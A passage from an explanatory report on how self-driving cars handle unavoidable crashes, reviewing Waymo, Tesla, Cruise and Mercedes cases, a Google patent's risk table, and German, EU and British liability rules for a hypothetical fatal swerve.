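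Daimler, then the parent company, said that the magazine had misquoted him. It said that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh the value of lives, that the company had never decided in favour of occupants, and that German law forbids choosing one person over another. This last claim goes further than section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, which Parliament passed five years later and which doesn't rank occupants against people outside. Daimler may have been thinking of criminal law and the constitution.

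Neither the remark nor the correction shows what any Mercedes software does, so regulation is better evidence. In December 2021 the German authorities approved Drive Pilot, a Mercedes system that takes over driving in slow motorway traffic, under UN Regulation 157. The regulation's limits on steering rule out swerving into others to save the occupants, but they do not specify how the software estimates what is safe.

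### What Waymo has disclosed

Waymo has publicly described one ranking, between people and animals. David Margines, a product manager there, told Berk that for large animals the priority is to reduce the risk of injury to people. For chipmunks and birds, the software takes into account that braking or swerving can be dangerous. Rule 7 of the German commission also puts people before animals. Margines didn't say how much risk to a person would justify hitting a dog.

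The company has also studied how crashes injure pedestrians, cyclists and scooter riders, including cyclists hit by opening car doors (Waymo, 2024). It could use this research to give its planner a separate injury estimate for each type of road user, but it doesn't say whether it does so or how it would weight the estimates. Automotive Fleet's *Waymo Patents Tech to Curtail Pedestrian Injuries* (2017) describes a patent for a car body that becomes less rigid just before it hits a pedestrian. This design needs no such weights, because it would help the pedestrian without endangering anyone else.

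When there is time, Waymo's cars can refer a decision to remote staff. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) describes a power cut that darkened traffic signals across a third of San Francisco in December 2025. The cars treated the dead signals as four-way stops, but sometimes requested confirmation from staff before proceeding. Because every car had the same design, many sent the same request at once, and there were too few staff to keep up. Cars stood still at dark junctions, though none crashed.

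### A table of penalties in a Google patent

The most explicit numbers come from *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2015), a patent that Google received in November 2015, before its car project became Waymo. In one example, a car is waiting behind a large truck that blocks its view of a traffic light, and it could move into the left lane to see better. The software multiplies the magnitude of each bad event by its probability and adds up the resulting penalties.

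| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| Being hit by an oncoming vehicle | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| Being hit from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| Being hit by the truck | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Losing information from the camera | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Losing information from another sensor | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
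| Interfering with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% or 0% | 50 or 0 |

If the car has no turn planned, the risks of changing lanes add up to 8 points. Knowing the state of the light is worth 100 points, and changing lanes raises the chance of reading it correctly from 60 to 90 per cent, a gain of 30 points. The score is 30 − 8 = 22, above the example's threshold of 10, so the car changes lanes. If it needs to turn right, the risks add up to 58 points and it stays in its lane.

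The penalty for hitting a pedestrian is 100,000 points whether the person is young or old, so this planner weighs types of collision without comparing individuals. It still trades passengers' safety against pedestrians'. With these penalties, a car would accept almost five times as high a chance of being hit by an oncoming vehicle as of hitting a pedestrian. The scale also puts lives and convenience in the same units. Missing the turn carries a penalty of 50 points, the same as a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian. Hardly anyone would defend that equivalence, and Teller and Lombrozo probably never intended it, but it follows from putting both penalties in one table.

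The example involves a lane change at a traffic light, not a crash, and the inventors call its details illustrative. Their legal claims cover the method of weighing information against risk and don't include the values in the table. A patent shows that someone worked out an idea and that an examiner accepted it as new, but not that any car uses it. Waymo received another patent in the same family in 2022 (Teller and Lombrozo 2022), so it still thought the idea worth protecting, but this is only weak evidence that its cars use it.

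Autoware, open-source driving software that many research groups and some companies use, has separate settings for how much room to leave when passing cars, lorries, bicycles and pedestrians. Baidu's Apollo, which is also open source, sorts road users into similar types. A planner can use these categories to give a cyclist more space than a parked car, but they don't include age or sex, so a planner that relies on them has no direct way to prioritise a child over an adult.

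### Values learned from Tesla drivers

Tesla's driving system has no comparable table. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI team, describes the design in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, a talk published in February 2026. A single neural network takes in video from eight cameras, along with speed, navigation instructions and sound, which he estimates at about two billion pieces of input for each decision. It outputs two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration or braking. Engineers call such a system end-to-end because no separate module detects a pedestrian and passes the result to a planner.

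A Tesla vice president uses a puddle as an example of a moral choice. A car can drive through it or briefly enter the oncoming lane, and the better option depends on whether a vehicle is coming and how far ahead the car can see. He thinks separate rules can't handle all such combinations. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes him as writing that self-driving cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems" and that robots trained on human data learn values aligned with human values.

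That is a learned trade-off, and it may be hard to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training clips include 1,000 cases in which a driver meets a cyclist on a narrow road. In 700 the driver squeezes past with 80 cm to spare, and in 300 the driver waits. A network that copies the most common choice will squeeze past. If an engineer first removes every clip with less than a metre of space, the network will learn to wait. Either way, the engineer who chose the clips has decided how much risk the cyclist bears, perhaps without thinking of it that way. Tesla's fleet can produce about 500 years of driving a day, and Elluswamy says his team puts a lot of work into identifying the interesting parts.

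Software that imitates human drivers also picks up their faults. Mobileye can tune its software to match how people drive in each city, but Shalev-Shwartz told Berk that being able to do this doesn't mean the company should. Tesla once recalled cars whose software allowed them to roll through stop signs, as many people do. Regulators could see that behaviour on the road, but they would find it much harder to notice if a car tended to give cyclists slightly less room than it gives lorries. Crashes are a further problem for this method because drivers' last-second actions are often reflexes, which are weak evidence of their values.

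Elluswamy argues that engineers can understand an end-to-end network by attaching probes that reconstruct the scene in three dimensions or explain a manoeuvre in writing. These probes can show whether the network has detected a pedestrian, but they don't directly show how much weight it gave the pedestrian's safety relative to the passenger's comfort. Much of the explicit reasoning also happens only in training, because it takes too long to do while driving.

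Testing is more promising. Tesla has trained a second network to generate realistic video for the driving network to respond to. Engineers use it to replay old mistakes, such as a car passing too close to a pedestrian with a dog, and to add new hazards to a recorded scene. It could also generate the paired crash scenes that a regulator would need to test the German ban on weighting by age. The scenes would have to be accurate, though. In one replay that Elluswamy showed, a stop sign had disappeared, which he considered unimportant in that case.

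### The collision in Santa Monica

Waymo's collision with the 9-year-old girl in Santa Monica is a well-documented case of a driverless car that could no longer avoid hitting someone. According to the NTSB, the empty car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left onto 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went around its front and ran across the street. The Waymo hit her near its right headlight, so she had already crossed most of the car's width.

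Waymo estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph. The robotaxi hit her at under 6 mph, with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had at 14 mph. According to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), police said that she had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard, and that first responders reported no injuries. Waymo later told regulators that she had minor injuries.

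The car's speed before she appeared matters at least as much as how quickly it reacted. The car was doing 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. If braking cut its speed from 17 to 6 mph, the same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car that started at anything below about 15.9 mph:

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9

On these rough figures, a car that had kept to 15 mph for another 40 feet would have stopped before it reached her. The calculation shows how much a choice made before the emergency can matter, but the margin is small and the speeds are approximate, so it doesn't prove that the car was going too fast.

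In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the car was cautious enough given the time of day and the children nearby. The inquiry covers how the software is intended to behave in and around school zones, in an estimated 3,067 vehicles. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, the safety researcher Koopman says he thinks calling such crashes unavoidable is unconvincing, because a careful human would have responded to the surroundings before any child ran out. KQED reports in *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that the crash was the second recorded contact between a Waymo and a child. NTSB gave no probable cause in its preliminary report of March 2026, and both federal investigations were still open in June.

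That month Waymo introduced a new benchmark, the Reference Driver, which models a careful and competent human (Waymo, 2026). *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind it. According to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026), the Reference Driver can also reproduce what a driver does in the run-up to a crash, which the model that produced the 14 mph figure cannot. Running the Santa Monica case through it, starting a block earlier, would partly answer Koopman.

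### Waymo's crash record

A single collision is weak evidence of how safe a fleet is. Waymo's safety data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had. The table gives the main types of injury crash.

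| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |

Waymo calculated these figures itself from crash reports that it must file with NHTSA, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculations. It raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74 per cent. The benchmarks exclude motorways, and Quartz (2026) points out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

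An earlier study of 7.1 million miles, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises, also found that Waymo's injury crash rate was 80 per cent below the human one, so the advantage has lasted while the mileage grew almost fortyfold. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers, and 90 per cent fewer than people driving new cars with modern safety systems.

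The German commission wanted crash software to lower the risk for every road user, and each group in the table has fewer injury crashes than it would with human drivers. But the reductions are unequal, and the figures don't separate children from adults or passengers from people in other vehicles. None of this shows how a Waymo would choose between two people. Still, Waymo appears to have achieved far more by preventing crashes than the Munich planner did in simulation by changing how it divided risk.

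### Whether dilemmas are common enough to matter

Many people in the industry conclude that the trolley problem is a distraction. Von Hugo said that 99 per cent of his engineers' work went into preventing such situations. Evans (2025), in *A Brief History of Automated Vehicle Ethics*, tells her audience to stop talking about it, since the ethics of these vehicles covers much more than critical moments. David Twohig, who has worked for Waymo, considers the dilemma a myth because a self-driving car should in theory never reach a point where it can't prevent a crash, according to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*. The Santa Monica crash is a counterexample, though it wasn't a dilemma, since nothing in the official account suggests that swerving would have endangered someone else.

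Philosophers and psychologists have made the argument more carefully. In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020), Julian De Freitas and colleagues argued that true dilemmas are very rare, and that a car could neither recognise one reliably nor control its motion well enough to carry out the choice. In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), Johannes Himmelreich pointed to a tension in such dilemmas, which require the car to have too little control to avoid a crash but enough to select the victim. He recommended studying ordinary situations, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view. Nyholm and Smids add that designers can consult many people and consider many factors, while the bystander at the switch in the trolley problem has only two options and no time to deliberate.

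The tension Himmelreich describes depends on speed. Suppose a car responds in 0.2 seconds and can either brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate sideways at 5 m/s². The table compares the distance it needs to stop with the forward distance it needs to move 1.8 m to the side, about the width of a car.

| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to move 1.8 m sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 6.0 m | 8.7 m |
| 50 km/h | 14.8 m | 14.6 m |
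| 70 km/h | 27.5 m | 20.4 m |
| 100 km/h | 53.8 m | 29.1 m |

At 50 km/h or less, a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop is also too close to swerve fully around it, so Himmelreich is nearly right about dry town streets. At 100 km/h, the car can still change its path for about 25 m after the point where it can no longer stop. Wet roads reduce grip for both braking and swerving. Waymo's record comes from slower streets, which may be one reason dilemmas have seemed so remote.

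Geoff Keeling replied to the sceptics in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020). He argued that even if cars never meet a textbook trolley case, they may have collisions in which they can't protect everyone, and designers need principles for those. The size of the fleet supports him, because even a tiny share of crashes could amount to many cases. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the number of police-reported crashes in the United States at about 6.7 million a year. If one in 10,000 left a real choice between victims, there would be 670 such cases annually. If automation reduced them by 82 per cent, the same as the reduction in Waymo's injury crashes, about 120 would remain. The one-in-10,000 figure is a guess, because crash records describe what happened and seldom the other paths a driver could have taken. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*,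 for example, sorts crashes by type, which doesn't show whether anyone had an alternative.

Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) features a researcher's simpler proposal to apply the existing social contract of driving, under which people owe one another a duty of care. A car that respects this duty would brake for someone who enters its path and wouldn't steer into someone who had done nothing wrong. This approach agrees with Mobileye's fifth rule and the German commission's protection of uninvolved people, and it doesn't require estimating anyone's worth.

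The sceptics have a strong case against building cars that score potential victims. A hundred or so dilemmas a year would hardly justify the effort, and the sensors couldn't supply the details. They have a weaker case against asking manufacturers what their cars will do, because a car that can't recognise a dilemma still brakes or swerves in one, and on a fast road that default determines who gets hurt. A company could publish the default in a sentence if an engineer had written it, but would first have to find out what it was if a neural network had learned it from other people's driving.

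## The Cruise crash of 2023 and the rule to pull over

Manufacturers also decide in advance what a driverless car does after a crash. On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. It then followed a rule to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m).

Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent looked for the technical causes. Cruise blacked out parts of Exponent's analysis, but the rest shows in unusual detail how a fixed rule can go wrong.

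### From the green light to the final stop

The empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light in the kerbside lane, with a Nissan on its left. When the light turned green, both cars set off across the junction. A woman then stepped onto the crossing on the far side, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The robotaxi's software predicted that she would clear its lane in time, so the car kept accelerating. She did clear it, but oncoming traffic blocked her way and she stopped in front of the Nissan. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking, and the impact threw her into the robotaxi's path. The driver later fled.

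The table uses figures from Exponent and from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which merges the published timelines. Times are in seconds before or after the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps onto the crossing | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
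| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | braking |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over | up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels triggers a stop | slowing |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only if it had sent the brake command by the moment she landed, 0.78 seconds before impact. It sent the command half a second later. A human driver would probably have hit her too, since people need more than a second to react even to a hazard they expect.

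But the software had an earlier warning, because it was tracking both the woman and the Nissan when they collided. Exponent's own figures suggest the robotaxi could have avoided the second collision by reacting to the first, although Exponent thinks the second might have been unavoidable even then. The robotaxi needed about 1.2 seconds to stop at these speeds, so if it had braked when the Nissan hit her, it would have stopped well short of where she landed. Koopman adds that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian on a crossing, whereas the robotaxi sped up by 8 mph while she was in its lane.

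### Which rule fired

After any contact, Cruise's software estimated how serious the collision was and chose a response based partly on what the car had hit and which side of the car had taken the impact. The software treated anything that wasn't a motor vehicle or other large object as a vulnerable road user, even something it couldn't identify. In this case a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but a side impact led to an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the edge of the road before parking.

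The software last recognised the woman as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact. This didn't affect what happened after the impact, because the rule also covered unidentified objects. But the software misjudged the location of the impact, which it inferred from her last tracked position. She was so low and close to the bumper that the laser scanners detected only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, an error that Exponent calls the root cause of the dragging.

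The second error was in the car's map. The car was already in the outermost lane when it stopped, so it had no need to move, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane and the software rejected the spot. If the software had identified the impact correctly, or if the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

Pulling over makes sense after a collision that only scrapes a door, because a car that stays in a traffic lane at night blocks the road and another driver may hit it. Cruise's cars had already drawn heavy criticism for blocking streets, and Koopman suggests that this criticism may have influenced the design.

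The rule is much harder to defend when the car may have hit a person. Someone who falls against the side of a car can end up under its rear wheels, so driving on would have been risky even if the collision had been a side impact, as the software classified it. Exponent says an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and wouldn't have driven on without investigating.

### What would have helped

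Better perception might have prevented the dragging. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs without identifying them. But sensors are least dependable in a collision, because a person can be too close to the car to detect. Any rule that depends on knowing exactly where the person is will therefore sometimes fail.

A rule to stay put after any contact with a possible person needs much less information. It would have worked here with the existing sensors, because the software had detected a collision and was treating the object as a vulnerable road user. However, the car may be left standing in traffic. Suppose staying put carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious second crash, and driving on with someone underneath always injures them seriously. The car should then stay put if the chance that someone is underneath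 is above 1 in 1,000, which it surely is after hitting a pedestrian. The rule would need exceptions for motorways and railway crossings, where staying put could be far more dangerous.

A call to a human could also have helped if the car had waited for an answer. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact. One of them saw the woman on the bonnet and heard the bumps, but the car had paused for only a twentieth of a second and was already pulling over. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after any detected collision, even if that holds up traffic.

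More discretion probably wouldn't have helped. A planner that weighed harms using the same data would have concluded that the woman was beside the car and that moving forward carried little risk. It would have stayed put, as the simpler rule requires, only if it had allowed for the possibility that a person its sensors had just lost was under the car.

Another fixed rule ended the dragging. The woman's body made one wheel turn at a different speed from the others, and the software was designed to stop the car when that happened. The software never detected that someone was trapped. Without this rule, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

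### The recall and the end of Cruise's robotaxis

In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed their software, replacing the fixed rule to pull over with a more cautious fixed rule to remain stationary after a crash like this one.

By then California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about it before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October. Staff at those briefings played or tried to play the full video but didn't mention the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it. The firm found no proof that the staff meant to mislead anyone.

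Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24 per cent of its workforce, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Koopman thinks the company's failure to communicate openly did it more damage than the crash. Cruise blacked out much of Exponent's section on collision responses, so outsiders still can't check what its cars would have done after other kinds of contact.

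### Whether EU law would have kept the car still

EU law might not have prevented the dragging. After an accident, the European Commission's approval rules require the system to aim to stop the vehicle and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. The Cruise car did both. The manoeuvre must end "in the safest possible place taking into account surrounding traffic and road infrastructure", with no mention of a person under the car.

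A lawyer could argue that the car had already reached a minimal risk condition when it first stopped. Under the regulation, a car may leave that condition only after confirmation that the cause of the manoeuvre has gone, but the car's own self-checks can provide this. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the crash, so a self-check might well have passed.

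An authority could condemn the result under the regulation's general duties to protect human life and minimise risk, but those duties are less useful to an engineer deciding what the car should do after a side impact. A clearer rule would forbid the car from moving after possible contact with a person until a human has confirmed that nobody is under it.

### Robotaxis that block emergency crews

Robotaxis more often cause trouble by standing still when they should move. According to the City & County of San Francisco's presentation *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), the fire department had logged about 50 written reports of robotaxi interference that year by early August. Some cars had stopped in the way of emergency vehicles, and others had driven into crews' operations.

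The largest recent failure came on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power in San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but a backlog of requests to remote staff left some cars waiting.

In a filing to California regulators, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes during the worst of the outage. In more than 96 per cent of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the other cars, of which there were at least 63 according to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA. One Waymo delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. In one case the company took almost an hour to respond to the city.

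Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Smith suggests other possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The system for sorting and assigning requests may have been poor, or the cars may have rejected the advice they received. Some robotaxis were also blocking one another, so staff may have needed to move them in a particular order.

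Smith's more basic objection is that the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition sets no minimum standard for where a car may stop. A car that stops in a busy lane to wait for help may therefore count as having reached safety, even if it is blocking an ambulance.

That happened in Austin, Texas, on 1 March 2026, when a Waymo stopped sideways across a road during a U-turn and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. A police officer scanned a code on the car to contact the company, then got in and drove it into a garage. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that the episode lasted under three minutes and that police said it had no serious consequences because the ambulance found another route. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time for more than 3,000 cars. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and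 police to bail out stuck robotaxis* found at least six emergencies in which police or firefighters had to move a Waymo themselves.

On 8 July 2026 NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of such interference. The agency rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and told companies that their cars must "get out of the way". It hadn't opened a formal investigation a week later, and Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) noted that it was unclear how the agency would punish a company. In San Francisco, a city supervisor wants to fine operators whose cars impede emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026).

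Texas has also tightened its rules. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that operators will need a licence and an emergency response plan, and that the state will oversee fleets more closely. A good plan could have shortened the delay in Austin by making it easier for police to reach the company or move the car. But a plan doesn't determine what a car may do by itself when it can let an ambulance through only by breaking a traffic rule.

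### Breaking a traffic rule to clear the way

Human drivers stopped at a red light often edge over the stop line to make room for an ambulance behind them. The EU regulation requires automated cars to respond appropriately to emergency vehicles and to obey national traffic rules. It doesn't specify which duty comes first if the car can't legally move out of the way.

There is a good case for letting the car cross a solid line or stop line to make way for an ambulance. These lines exist mainly to prevent collisions, and a car that crosses one at walking pace with a clear view puts hardly anyone at risk, while delaying an ambulance can lead to a death. But a car might mistake a siren in the next street for one behind it, and every car with the same software could repeat the error. Pressure to keep roads clear may also have contributed to Cruise's pull-over rule, and NHTSA's letter adds to that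 pressure.

A police officer at the scene is the best person to give permission, since officers already direct drivers through red lights. But the car has to be able to follow the instruction. In August 2025 the highway patrol turned traffic around near a fire at Redwood City, California, and a Waymo employee explained that the company's car couldn't turn around. Remote staff could give permission when no officer is there, much as the technical supervisor does under German law, but this can work badly when hundreds of cars need help at once, as happened in the San Francisco power cut. Standards for these workers also vary widely between companies, as US senator Markey (2026) told NHTSA.

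Cars therefore need some permission in advance. Legislators could list the minor rules that a car may break for an emergency vehicle, such as crossing a solid line or a stop line, and cap the speed. The EU regulation already has a suitable cap of 6 km/h, which applies when an operator asks a car to move to a better place nearby after a minimal risk manoeuvre. At that speed, a car takes about three seconds to move 5 m, roughly its own length. A car could use the listed exceptions without asking if it detected an emergency vehicle close behind and had a clear path, and would need a human's permission for anything else. This would leave the car very little moral discretion, because the legislators would already have decided which risks were acceptable.

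The duty to stay put after hitting a person should override all of these permissions. Emergency crews reached the Cruise car about eight minutes after the crash and asked its remote staff to keep it where it was until they could free the woman.

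## One crash under German, EU, British and American liability law

Suppose three pedestrians step into the road in front of an empty driverless taxi that can't stop in time. Its software steers it into the cycle lane, where it hits and kills a cyclist who has done nothing wrong. The pedestrians are unhurt. The table shows how the cyclist's family would fare under four sets of rules. The EU rules apply in Germany alongside the national ones.

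| Law | Who pays first | What the family must prove | Does the software's choice matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, road traffic | the operator's insurer | that the car caused the death in operation | no |
| EU, product liability | the maker | a defect that caused the death, with help from presumptions | yes |
| Britain | the car's insurer | that the car was driving itself and at least partly caused the death | only if the insurer tries to recover its money |
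| United States | whoever the court finds liable | usually negligence or a defect | yes |

### The German keeper pays whatever the car chose

Under German law, liability falls first on the keeper (*Halter*), the person or company that runs the car at its own expense, which here is the taxi operator. Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, the keeper must pay for any death or injury the car causes in operation, and the family needn't prove that anyone was at fault. Force majeure is a defence. Diestel, in *Die Haftung für Unfälle mit autonomen Fahrzeugen*, concludes that a steering error doesn't qualify because it comes from inside the car, though a hacking attack that nobody could have prevented might.

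The family can claim treatment and funeral costs, the maintenance the cyclist would have owed to dependants, and a sum for grief. They can claim directly from the keeper's compulsory insurer. When a car drives autonomously, the Act caps the total for deaths and injuries at €10 million per accident, twice the ordinary limit, so the cap would rarely limit what the family receives after a single death.

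It doesn't help the operator that the car saved three people. Schwartz (2025), in *Außervertragliche Haftung für selbstfahrende Fahrzeuge*, argues that the defence of necessity, which a human driver can sometimes plead, doesn't fit a programmed choice. The keeper therefore has to pay even if the car met every requirement of the Act, because a programmed choice to hit someone is one of the risks of running the car. That seems right, since the pedestrians benefited from the cyclist's death and it would be odd if this left the cyclist's family with nothing.

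To claim more than the cap, the family would have to prove fault. The remote technical supervisor could not have influenced a swerve that took about a second. But the supervisor must respond to signals about the car's condition and switch off the driving function at once when the system indicates that this is necessary. If the car had reported a faulty sensor ten minutes earlier and the supervisor had ignored the message, the family would have a much better case. The keeper must ensure that the supervisor's tasks are done, and Schwartz reads this duty as protecting other road users, so they can sue over a breach. The family can also demand the car's stored data from the keeper if they need it for their claim.

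### Whether killing one to save three is a defect

The family could also sue the maker, and the keeper's insurer might do so to recover what it has paid. Schwartz and Diestel both analyse the German Product Liability Act, under which a product is defective if it doesn't offer the safety people are entitled to expect. Schwartz thinks a driverless car would be defective if it had no system for limiting unavoidable harm, or if it always put its occupants first. Diestel likewise sees a design defect if the crash software is missing or inadequate and the car makes an objectively wrong decision. It is hard to decide whether steering at the cyclist was objectively wrong.

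German legal scholars disagree about that. Eric Hilgendorf of the Ethics Commission holds that killing an innocent person remains unlawful even when it saves several others, but that makers must still keep the number of victims as low as possible. Wagner, whom Schwartz also discusses, replies that software which meets this duty isn't defective, so the maker has done nothing unlawful. He argues that society has always accepted some deaths from road traffic and should use technology that reduces them, even if a few people die because of it.

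Schwartz agrees with Wagner, partly for a practical reason. If makers had to pay regardless of what their software did, they would have no incentive to limit the number of victims. They might save money by sacrificing two old people to spare one young person, since damages for the old are likely to be lower. He would therefore free a maker from liability if its software chose the lesser harm, and leave the keeper's insurer to compensate the family.

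The first part of this argument is hasty, because a maker that pays for every death has a reason to cause fewer of them. The second part is stronger, because liability gives companies a reason to reduce their payouts, which doesn't always reduce harm.

Diestel would let software count victims as long as it doesn't shift risk from the people who created the risk to uninvolved people. When that limit conflicts with reducing harm in a choice between lives, he gives priority to reducing harm. Even lawyers who accept counting could therefore disagree about whether the cyclist was uninvolved.

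A court might also be unable to check the car's reasoning. Schwartz imagines a choice between hitting six people who each have a low risk of dying and two who each have a medium risk. With illustrative risks of 10 and 30 per cent, each option has 0.6 expected deaths, so a tiny error in either estimate decides who gets hit. A court cannot infer a defect from the outcome either. A car that steers towards someone with a 10 per cent risk of death, to avoid someone with a 90 per cent risk, has chosen sensibly even if the first person dies.

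### Whether anyone committed a crime

With no driver to charge, a German prosecutor would have to look at the engineers, the managers and the operator's staff. The company can't be convicted, because Germany rejects criminal liability for corporations. In *Regulating driving automation in the European Union*, Gless and Ligeti (2023) warn that victims will have a criminal case less often as people hand over more of the driving to machines. EU law doesn't fill this gap, because it sets technical standards and leaves each member state to decide whether to punish breaches under administrative or criminal law.

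Negligent homicide requires a breach of a duty of care and a death that the accused could have foreseen. Foreseeability is easy to prove when engineers have written software for this kind of emergency. A prosecutor could even ask whether the engineers knowingly accepted that someone would die, which German law can treat as intent.

Necessity is a weak defence for the developers, since the prevailing view rules out offsetting one life against another and nobody was in an emergency when writing the software. A better defence is that they took only a permitted risk, because they built a system the law requires, tested it properly and made the roads safer overall. The Ethics Commission used a similar argument when it compared carmakers with airbag makers, who don't have to pay for a rare misfire if they have done everything reasonable to prevent it.

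An airbag doesn't select its victim, though. If the company's files contained an instruction to steer at bystanders whenever this would save more people, the defence would depend on whether the judges agreed with Hilgendorf or Wagner. On Hilgendorf's view, they could at least pass a lighter sentence. Schwartz points out that civil law lacks this option, since the maker is either liable or not. If the files contained only an instruction to brake in lane, there would be little to prosecute.

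### What the new EU directive changes

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes it easier to sue a manufacturer. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so a taxi sold earlier stays under the old rules unless someone later modifies it substantially. A software update can count as such a modification. The German cabinet approved a bill to adopt the directive in December 2025.

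The directive explicitly treats software as a product. Under the old law, Schwartz and Diestel had to argue that it was one. The family must prove that the car was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it. But once they present a plausible case, the court can order the maker to hand over relevant evidence, with some protection for trade secrets.

The court must presume a defect if the maker withholds that evidence, if the car did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the family only has to show that a defect is likely. The maker can rebut each of these presumptions.

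How much these rules help the family depends on why the car steered at the cyclist. If the records showed that it did so because the pedestrians were younger, it would have broken the EU's ban on weighting people by personal characteristics, and the court would presume a defect. If it did so only to hit one person instead of three, no EU rule clearly forbids that, and the family would have to argue that people are entitled to expect a car not to do it.

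The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to bring, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The cyclist's family probably loses little, because the proposal left existing EU rules on transport liability untouched, and Gless and Ligeti doubted that it would have applied to automated driving at all.

### Britain moves the argument to the insurers

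Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car must compensate the family if the car was driving itself and at least partly caused the accident. The family doesn't have to prove a defect or explain the swerve, and the Act doesn't cap compensation for death or injury. The insurer can then try to recover the money from anyone who would have been liable to the family, such as the maker.

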